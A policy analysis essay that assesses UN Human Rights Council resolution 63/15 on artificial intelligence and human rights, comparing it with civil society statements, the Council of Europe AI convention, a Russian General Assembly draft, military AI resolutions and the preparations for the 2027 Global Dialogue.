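Shany calls resolution 63/15 "a welcome development" but thinks it "falls short in several ways". The facial recognition case gives some support to this view. Most of the resolution's requests let governments decide what is appropriate, so a government that buys the system, assesses it and uses it at every demonstration could claim to have followed them.

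The civil society statement that ISHR published a day after the adoption is more specific. Its signatories welcomed the resolution's recognition that AI affects economic, social and cultural rights. Derechos Digitales' 2024 *Joint Civil Society Statement UN General Assembly Resolution on AI* had complained that the Assembly neglected human rights in favour of development. The Council has partly addressed that complaint by treating some of the same subjects as matters of rights.

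The praise is a little generous, however. In Shany's account, health and education appear mainly as areas where AI can help. Most of the rights he lists as at risk, such as privacy, expression and political participation, are civil and political, with decent labour standards the clearest exception. Yet AI can also harm health and education. A hospital's software may put poor patients lower on a waiting list because it uses lower past spending on their care as a sign that they are less ill. Those patients would want the Council to count that as a threat to their right to health, which a general mention of health care as a benefit does not do.

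The signatories' approval is easier to share on the environment. Governments promised in the Compact to promote sustainability over the life of digital technologies, but they were thinking mainly of the efficient use of resources. A data centre can use less water per calculation than any other in the country and still empty the wells of a neighbouring village. Once the harm is treated as a question of rights, the villagers can ask whether anyone consulted them or assessed the effect on them in particular, and who will compensate them. The signatories want the core group to go further into the environmental harms of AI. Asking operators to publish each data centre's electricity and water use would be a sensible start, because villagers need those figures to show what emptied their wells.

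The same statement regrets that the effects of AI on freedom of assembly and association, and the harm from surveillance, are "not sufficiently addressed in the text". The signatories regard the use of AI for surveillance and control as an existing threat, and they are right that the resolution doesn't address it sufficiently. The Council mentioned privacy and profiling, and a lawyer could bring the nurse's case under either, but privacy is mostly about what the state knows about one person. The damage to assembly comes when the nurse's colleagues hear what happened and stay at home. Some of them may never have appeared on a camera, so an impact assessment that looked only at the people in the database would miss them.

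The AI resolution may leave the subject out because Algeria and Egypt, which both restrict demonstrations heavily, belonged to the core group. A more respectable but less likely reason is that other UN resolutions deal with it. The Council has separate resolutions on peaceful protest, privacy and civil society, and in 2023 ECNL credited the one on civil society, along with resolution 53/29, with strengthening protection for civic space in debates on AI. In November 2026 Norway led a resolution on human rights defenders and new technologies through a General Assembly committee, and ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026) called that resolution a landmark. But the AI resolution does include cultural diversity, labour standards and open models, which the UN also addresses elsewhere.

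The signatories also regret that the Council did not use stronger language on how AI increases the risks for groups that have long faced discrimination. In resolution 63/15 the Council expressed concern for people in vulnerable situations, but in resolution 53/29 it had also named Indigenous Peoples and people in rural areas, and had done so in an operative paragraph. "Vulnerable situations" can include all of these groups, but the phrase leaves out the causes of their vulnerability. For example, if the police have stopped young men from one minority for decades, a facial recognition system that searches police photographs will keep returning their faces. The signatories wanted the Council to recognise that AI amplifies this kind of harm.

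The International Commission of Jurists is more positive. Velez calls the Council's work on new technologies at the session a "concrete salutary contribution" and singles out the AI resolution, emphasising its insistence that technical capacity should not be concentrated among a few actors.

This concern is real, but governments had already recognised in the Compact that an inclusive digital economy requires them to tackle concentrations of technological capacity and market power. The Council added the connection to human rights, and that connection is sound. The government in the example depends on its foreign supplier to tell it how often the system makes mistakes. The supplier may refuse, and a small country has little power to insist.

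The resolution's measures fall far short of addressing the concern about concentrated capacity. Technology transfer and open models don't change who owns the chips and data centres on which the models run. Competition law and shared public computing centres could do more. If the government had built its facial recognition system domestically from an open model, capacity would be less concentrated, but the nurse would still have lost her job. So a government can enthusiastically adopt the part of the resolution that the Commission likes most while ignoring what the other civil society groups care about most.

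### Is agreement worth the weaker wording?

bdnews24.com reported that Bangladesh's mission treated the consensus as an achievement in itself. A further argument for the sponsors is that a Council resolution has no legal force, so its influence depends on governments' willingness to have it quoted to them. Countries with the most intrusive uses of AI can dismiss a text they reject as somebody else's opinion for good, but if they accept a milder one, their own citizens, journalists and judges can use it against them.

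A text led by Bangladesh is harder to dismiss as a Western project. China abstained in 2021 and dissociated itself in 2023, so it could say it had never agreed to the Council's resolutions on new technologies. Many developing countries also have good reason to distrust rules on AI written by the countries that sell it.

The UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 59/11 without a vote in 2025, and China joined the consensus, even though the text included the call to stop using unlawful AI. This suggests that the Council can agree on a strong text. Delegates in 2026 therefore had no need to drop or weaken that call to reach consensus.

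The sponsors' case is stronger on protests. A sentence against identifying peaceful demonstrators would probably have led someone to ask for a vote. The Council does sometimes decide by vote, and according to Velez it renewed its investigations of Russia, Sudan and Venezuela that way at the same session. But an investigation needs only a majority and a budget, while a standard depends on persuading the governments it criticises, which are the ones that would have voted against it.

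Even so, a standard is worth little if governments accept it because they can carry on as before. If an explicit sentence on protests had passed by, say, 30 votes to 10, the nurse's lawyer could have cited it in the 30 countries that voted for it. The consensus text contains only general statements on privacy, oversight and remedy, which the lawyer could already find in older documents. Consensus was the right aim for development and access to technology, where governments broadly want the same thing, but on surveillance it mostly let them avoid the question.

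### A global law on AI and human rights?

Shany asks in his title whether the resolution is a step towards a global AI human rights law. In the text he claims only that it shows the growing interest of states and international organisations in specifying human rights standards for AI.

Governments could create a global law of this kind by negotiating a treaty or by developing customary law. Customary law requires consistent behaviour as well as resolutions, and as long as police forces keep buying facial recognition for use on crowds, it will be hard to argue that custom forbids it. The vaguer a resolution is, the less evidence it provides even of what governments believe the law to be. If every government agrees that AI needs "appropriate safeguards", that is good evidence of a rule requiring appropriate safeguards, but not of a rule requiring any particular safeguard.

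Resolution 63/15 is most likely to have an effect through legal interpretation. Judges and treaty bodies often have to decide what an old right means for a new technology. The resolution helps them a little, because governments have confirmed that international law applies to AI from design to governance and have agreed on a list of rights that AI may affect. If a government argued in court that its covenant obligations did not cover software, it would now have to explain why it had accepted the opposite at the Human Rights Council.

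The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union and the UN Human Rights Council, chose a treaty. It adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Kriebitz and Corrigan count it among the major steps in international AI regulation. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe members. Once in force, it binds the states that ratify it, unlike a UN resolution.

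In the facial recognition case, a party to the convention must repeatedly identify and assess the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must make sure that people affected by significant decisions can get enough information to contest them and can complain to an authority. It must also consider whether particular uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Within two years of joining, and regularly after that, it must report to a conference of all the parties on what it has done. Resolution 63/15 does not require governments to report on how they have followed it.

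The government could still use the convention's exemption for national security, because many governments would describe the surveillance of an opposition march as a national security matter. Exempt activities must still comply with international human rights law, but then the nurse is relying on the older law again. The duty to consider a ban also leaves each state party to judge whether a use is incompatible with human rights, as the UN's wording does.

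Resolution 63/15 is wider than the convention in some respects. It has no comparable exemption for national security, it may reach military AI, and it covers the environment and unequal access to technology, which matter less to the mostly rich countries that wrote the convention. The 46 members and the European Union negotiated the convention with 11 other states, including the United States, Japan and Mexico but none from Africa. Of the eight countries in the core group for resolution 63/15, only Austria and Greece took part in those negotiations. Countries elsewhere can join the convention, but others have already settled its text.

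The convention also has no court that could hear the nurse's case. In Europe she would go to the European Court of Human Rights, which applies an older treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. That court decided a similar case in July 2023. Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. The police found pictures of him online, apparently used facial recognition to identify and locate him, and arrested him a few days later. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of his demonstration. The European court held unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression, and that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society governed by the rule of law.

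Russia had by then left the Council of Europe, so Glukhin had little prospect of seeing the judgment carried out. Reaching that judgment required a binding right, a person who could show what had happened to him, and a court with jurisdiction over the police, but not an AI treaty. Resolution 63/15 may help courts elsewhere interpret such rights. But most people outside Europe and the Americas have no regional human rights court with comparable powers, and for them finding a court with jurisdiction is a bigger obstacle than how the right is interpreted.

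## October to December 2026: where the resolution sits among other UN processes

In September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI in the General Assembly's general debate, the annual speeches by national leaders. Only five had done so four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). AI came up more often than climate change or human rights. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, concluded that AI governance had to be "human-centered, inclusive and attentive to the needs of developing countries". At the time, his government was leading the negotiation of resolution 63/15 in Geneva. Over the next two months, diplomats in New York considered several other AI texts and found one of them much harder to agree on.

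### Who does what

No single UN body is in charge of AI. Governments have divided the work roughly by subject, and the Council's resolution has some connection with each part.

| Body | Its work on AI at the end of 2026 | Connection with resolution 63/15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human Rights Council | AI and human rights, in general and in resolutions on narrower subjects | Adopted it; will discuss AI in June 2027 |
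| OHCHR | Reports to the Council, advice to governments | Must write a report within about a year |
| Scientific Panel | Evidence on civilian AI | The preamble mentions its first report |
| Global Dialogue | Yearly discussion of civilian AI | The preamble mentions the first meeting |
| UNESCO | Ethics of AI | The preamble mentions its work |
| General Assembly, First Committee | Military AI | Some of the same law applies |
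| General Assembly, Second Committee | AI and development | Similar concerns about access and concentration |
| General Assembly, Third Committee | Human rights, including those of activists who face new technologies | Considers the Council's annual report |

Most of these connections are weak. Apart from the Council itself, OHCHR is the only body in the table that has to do anything because of resolution 63/15.

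A few governments connect these processes more effectively than the cross-references do. Austria belongs to the core groups on both AI and new technologies. Together with five Latin American countries, it also put forward the UN Human Rights Council's *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (2022). South Korea leads the new-technologies series in Geneva, shares the lead on military AI in New York, and has co-chaired the preparations for the next Global Dialogue since October, but it was not in the core group for resolution 63/15.

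### The Russian draft in the Second Committee

On 24 November the Second Committee approved a Russian draft on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) dates the vote to 25 November, but Russian media had published the result before midnight on the 24th in New York.)

Reports differ on the number of abstentions. EconoTimes, which relies on a UN press release, gives 47. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) and other Russian reports give 42, but they all seem to rely on one source, Russia's deputy ambassador Dmitry Chumakov. Two other votes in the same batch drew 183 and 184 states. With 47 abstentions, the AI vote would also total 183, so 47 is a little more likely. However, EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for a trade draft and may have confused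 the two votes. On either count, more states withheld support than gave it.

According to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026), the draft was meant to review the first year of the Panel and the Dialogue and to confirm that governments supported them. It covers technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity, the digital divide and "digital sovereignty", which usually means a state's control over the technology and data it depends on. The Russian online newspaper Vek (2026) adds that the text warns against a small group of companies and states monopolizing AI, and that it excludes military uses. Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), the newspaper of Russia's parliament, reports a passage on the need to respect, protect and promote human rights at every stage of an AI system's life.

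The Russian mission said that these ideas on technology and development had come together in a single text for the first time. That is an exaggeration, since China's 2024 resolution already covered technology transfer and the digital divide, and the Compact covered concentrated market power.

The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. It probably meant open-source software, because RAPSI reports that critics had complained about the attention the draft gave to it. EconoTimes reports that Ireland, on behalf of the European Union, complained that the text broke with something governments had already agreed, and that it was an attempt to steer a separate UN digital policy process before they had discussed its substance. That process is presumably the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand,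 called its objections mainly procedural. Britain correctly said the vote showed that the text did not have consensus, though this is not an argument against the text's content.

Russia denied creating duplicate processes. Chumakov said his delegation had removed the most disputed passages and that Western governments were using pretexts to delay decisions on sharing technology and helping poorer countries. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI, using it and setting the rules for it.

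Cuba's point is fair, but Chumakov's account of the opposition is too simple. Paraguay, a developing country, voted against. Zambia abstained because developing countries had no secured funding to take part meaningfully in the second Dialogue. EconoTimes reports that even Mexico, which voted in favour, called for respect for the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies.

The Second Committee can only recommend drafts to the General Assembly. In 2025, for instance, it sent the Assembly a list that included a text on information technology for sustainable development (UN General Assembly, 2025). The Assembly was due to take up the Russian draft in December 2026, but it had probably not acted by the first days of the month, because it usually deals with the committee's drafts shortly before Christmas. The same states vote in both bodies, so the Assembly's result is unlikely to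 be very different from the committee's.

### Why the Council's text passed without a vote

The Council's resolution and the Russian draft are more alike than the results suggest. Both deal with technology transfer, cultural diversity and the concentration of AI in a few hands. The resolution also promotes open models, much as the Russian draft seems to have promoted open-source technology. Austria and Greece, both EU members, helped write the resolution.

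Council membership is part of the explanation. The United States was not a member of the Human Rights Council in 2026, so it could not have asked for a vote on resolution 63/15 even if it had disliked the passage on open models. In New York every state has a vote. But membership does not account for Japan and Switzerland, which voted against the Russian draft in November. Both were Council members in October, and either could have asked for a vote there.

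The sponsors probably mattered more. Russia's co-sponsors, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. European governments that oppose Russia's war in Ukraine had little reason to give Russia a diplomatic success, whatever the text said about AI. Egypt, Austria and Greece were all in the core group that wrote resolution 63/15 in September. In November, Egypt voted for the Russian draft, while the EU, to which Austria and Greece belong, opposed it. Since the three had worked together on a text about AI two months earlier, AI itself is unlikely to have divided them.

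The Russian draft also concerned the Panel and the Dialogue, which governments had spent months negotiating in 2025 and whose future they had left to be decided in 2027. An early assessment can give one side an advantage in the 2027 negotiation, especially if it quotes selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the first Dialogue, as critics accused the Russian draft of doing. The Council mentioned the Panel and the Dialogue but gave them no new instructions.

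The 57 votes against do not show opposition to the Panel, since only the United States and Paraguay voted no when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February. The vote itself was not unusual, because the committee voted on 12 of its 13 texts, including one on sand and dust storms that three states opposed. The number of opponents is a more significant change. Mishra reported that the American AI resolution of March 2024 and the Chinese one that July both passed without a vote. A Chinese-led text in 2026 might have done better than Russia's, so the split is weak evidence that agreement on AI is now impossible in New York.

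### The military resolutions

Governments agree more widely about military AI, at least at the level of a General Assembly resolution. On 30 October the First Committee approved a text led by South Korea and the Netherlands for the third year in a row, with the support of 171 states. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, writes that the UN had "adopted" the text, but the full Assembly still had to act on it, as with the Russian draft. The new version provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, which may become a regular forum alongside the Global Dialogue on civilian AI.

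Nguyen calls it the only UN resolution of its kind. This is correct if "its kind" means resolutions on military AI in general, but the Assembly has also adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023.

The first resolution in the South Korean and Dutch series, 79/239 of December 2024, affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain throughout its life cycle, and named human rights law alongside the UN Charter and humanitarian law. The military texts treat human rights law as one body of applicable law in a discussion about peace and security, where delegates are mostly concerned with escalation, accidents and the conduct of hostilities.

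How much human rights law adds depends on the situation. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the right to life continues to apply in war, but that humanitarian law determines which killings are arbitrary. Human rights law will therefore seldom lead to a different answer from humanitarian law when a targeting system picks out a tank on a battlefield. It matters more when an army runs a checkpoint in occupied territory and uses AI to decide whom to detain, or when soldiers help to police a city. It also gives relatives a basis for demanding an investigation and a remedy after an unlawful death, which the First Committee is not equipped to provide.

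If Yuval Shany is right that the law Resolution 63/15 refers to may include the law of armed conflict, a diplomat at the structured dialogue could cite the resolution to argue that people harmed by military AI need access to remedies. But the resolution doesn't explain how human rights law and the law of armed conflict apply together to AI, and the officials who attend disarmament meetings may never have read it. South Korea, which works on both subjects, could help address this.

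### Preparing the second Global Dialogue

On 16 October the president of the General Assembly appointed ambassadors Cha Ji-hoon of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis to lead preparations for the second Global Dialogue. The meeting is scheduled for 3 and 4 May 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). It should be in New York, since the Dialogue alternates between New York and Geneva.

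Cha and Williams have a harder job than the first co-chairs, who only had to summarize what people said. They must consult governments and look for "common understandings" on AI governance that can inform the review of the Compact. They know from the November vote that many governments will resist a conclusion that looks settled in advance. They also have to deal with the problem Zambia raised. If a country cannot pay for its experts to travel, its ambassador will read out a statement, and the common understandings will mostly reflect what the better-funded delegations know.

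Visas may also be a problem. Some participants struggled to get them for Geneva in July. The host in New York is the United States, which in September kept the Palestinian president from attending the general debate for the second year running, Xinhua reports. That was an exceptional political case, but civil society groups from countries on poor terms with Washington have reason to worry.

The Council's resolution could save the co-chairs some work on human rights. It contains agreed wording on meaningful oversight, remedies, non-discrimination and the participation of developing countries, and no member of the Council asked for a vote on it. But only 47 states sit on the Council, so in New York the others, including the United States, can say they were not asked to agree to that wording.

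The calendar makes matters worse.

| Date | Event | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the Council's session of early 2027 | OHCHR meeting on its June 2026 study | Resolution 59/11 |
| 3 and 4 May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue | Assembly resolution 79/325 |
| June 2027 | Council discussion on AI | Resolution 63/15 |
| Mid-2027 | Next new-technologies resolution, if the series keeps to its two-year rhythm | Resolutions of 2019 to 2025 |
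| About September 2027 | OHCHR report on AI | Resolution 63/15 |
| From September 2027 | Review of the Compact | Global Digital Compact |
| Early 2028 | OHCHR studies on AI and disinformation and on new threats to free expression | Council resolutions of July 2026 |

The Council will hold its discussion a month after the Dialogue, and OHCHR will finish its report four months after it. Both will come too late for Cha and Williams, but the governments that review the Compact could still use the report. For the Dialogue in May, the most useful human rights material is likely to be OHCHR's June 2026 study and the record of its early 2027 meeting, both of which the Council requested in 2025.

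### Questions for the Panel

Several of the Council's statements raise factual questions that the Scientific Panel could investigate within its own mandate. For example, it could study how much worse chatbots answer medical questions in Bengali or Yoruba than in English, whether communities near data centres lose access to water, and how much time and training officials need before they start to catch errors in the AI recommendations they review. The Council has no authority over the Panel, and mentioning the Panel's first report does not oblige the Panel to do anything.

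The last of these is probably the most valuable. The Council wants human oversight to be "meaningful", and the Panel reported in July that adding a human reviewer does not automatically improve results. If the Panel could identify the conditions under which it does, governments could put them in a regulation, and the Panel would not have to recommend any policy. The Panel can publish thematic briefs, so it need not wait for its next yearly report. Nobody in Geneva can make it choose this subject, but a group of governments could suggest it at the Dialogue.

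### Beside the new-technologies resolutions

Nothing known about resolution 63/15 suggests that it replaces the series on new and emerging technologies. The series also covers subjects outside AI, and its 2025 text contains the Council's clearest call to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law. If South Korea and its partners keep to their usual schedule, they will present the next resolution in the series in mid-2027, around the session at which the Council discusses AI under Bangladesh's resolution.

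The two texts draw on different sets of countries. The 2025 draft before the UN Human Rights Council had 40 initial sponsors, most of them European, and more countries signed later. Morocco was the only African country among the initial 40, and only Austria and Greece were also among the eight states that later led resolution 63/15. Bangladesh's initiative therefore gave governments such as Algeria, Egypt, Kuwait and Nepal leading roles on a subject that mainly European and middle-income countries had led in the Council until then.

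This was a good reason for a second text in 2026, but not for keeping two forever. Two core groups negotiating on the same technology in alternate years are likely to produce small differences in wording, and the Council already has three versions of its call on unlawful AI. A sensible division would leave AI to Bangladesh's group, provided it takes over the 2025 call in full, and let South Korea's group return to coordination, technical standards and technologies that get less attention. Merging the groups would be tidier, but governments seldom give up a resolution associated with them, and a merged group might struggle to agree on surveillance.

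South Korea seems willing to raise the subject that resolution 63/15 handles most weakly. At a conference in Seoul in December, Shin Hee-sun, a deputy director-general at the country's foreign ministry, highlighted the risks of AI surveillance and automated hiring (Kumar, 2026, *EU, Korea call for stronger human rights safeguards in AI era*). She also warned that as machines become more autonomous, it may become harder to establish who is responsible for harm.

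### Can OHCHR do the work?

By early 2028 OHCHR has to hold a meeting on its last AI study, help prepare a Council discussion, and write a new report and two studies. It must also continue the regular online meetings of UN bodies that work on digital technology. The disinformation study alone is to cover synthetic media, automated systems and coordinated campaigns, including foreign interference, and OHCHR must consult technical experts, civil society and others for it, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression*.

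OHCHR will probably deliver all of these. It produced the reports it had thought at risk in 2026, and it has a recent study to build on. It could also send governments and companies one questionnaire for the three written products, which overlap a good deal. But it may not be able to afford its own research, such as interviews with people who have lost benefits because of an algorithm. A report based on written submissions mostly reflects the views of organisations with staff to write them.

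The damage to the Council's independent experts may be more serious, because a late OHCHR report still arrives, but if an expert loses a report, nobody else will necessarily write it. According to a civil society statement that ISHR published in October, savings have already cut reporting and resources for the special procedures, affecting about one in four thematic mandates. Much of the Council's best work on AI has come from these experts, beginning with David Kaye's 2018 report. *A call for gender responsive regulation in a new digital age* (Mullen, 2026) describes how the working group on discrimination against women and girls called in June 2026 for AI regulation that takes account of gender. Less than four months later, the Council adopted its first resolution on women, girls and digital technologies by consensus.

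Late or missing payments, above all from the United States, are a main reason the UN is short of cash. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are supposed to pay about 42% of its regular budget between them, so the UN's capacity to examine AI depends heavily on the countries it would most need to examine. Neither government has much interest in closer scrutiny of its AI industry, but the shortfall affects the whole organisation and need not reflect an attempt to avoid that scrutiny.

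Velez notes that the UN is facing a major restructuring while it chooses a new Secretary-General. The Panel and the Dialogue both depend on existing resources and donations. António Guterres pressed harder for them than most governments did, and his successor may have other priorities.

In September, Volker Türk said he would write to AI companies and urge them to take immediate steps within their control to reduce risks, according to Arete News. This is useful work that takes few resources and did not require a resolution. Companies can ignore such letters, as they can reports.

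### One forum too many?

There are obvious arguments against adding another forum. AI already comes up in three committees of the General Assembly, in the Panel and the Dialogue, at UNESCO, and in Council resolutions on privacy, expression, disinformation, women and disability. A small country may have four or five diplomats in Geneva to follow everything from refugees to trade. Each new AI negotiation takes some of their time, and large delegations gain influence when small ones stay away. A government that dislikes strict wording can also quote the mildest UN text on a subject. Officials deciding whether to buy a piece of software are left with many documents that agree on principles but differ in detail.

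These problems are real, and they apply to resolution 63/15 as much as to the Russian draft. The usual reply, that the forums have different jobs, is not a very strong defence of writing more texts, because most of what the Council said about AI and development in 2026 had already been said in New York. Civil society groups treated the texts as complementary in 2024, when they asked governments to use the Assembly's AI resolution together with other UN texts on human rights, in a joint statement published by Article 19.

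The reply is a much stronger defence of the Council's other work than of its resolutions. For example, an army might buy software that predicts which people are likely to attack its soldiers, and the interior ministry might later use it to decide who may travel abroad. The First Committee would discuss the army's use of the software. The Panel and the Dialogue would consider only the ministry's use, and the Second Committee might ask whether poor countries had access to the technology. None of them would hear from a man turned back at the airport. A special rapporteur could write to the government on his behalf and publish the letter, and other states could question the government about the software in the Universal Periodic Review. The law that the rapporteur and those states rely on protects him whichever ministry runs the program.

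Civil society coalitions proposed in July that the review cover AI, which would be a practical place to start. ISHR notes that the current cycle ends in 2027. Before the next one begins, the Council could ask every government to report on the AI systems it uses to make decisions about people. This would need no new body and little money, and the governments' reports would give OHCHR, the Panel and civil society information they mostly lack about which systems are in use. It would not cover every country, since the United States has stopped cooperating with the review, but most other states still take part, including many that buy American companies' systems.
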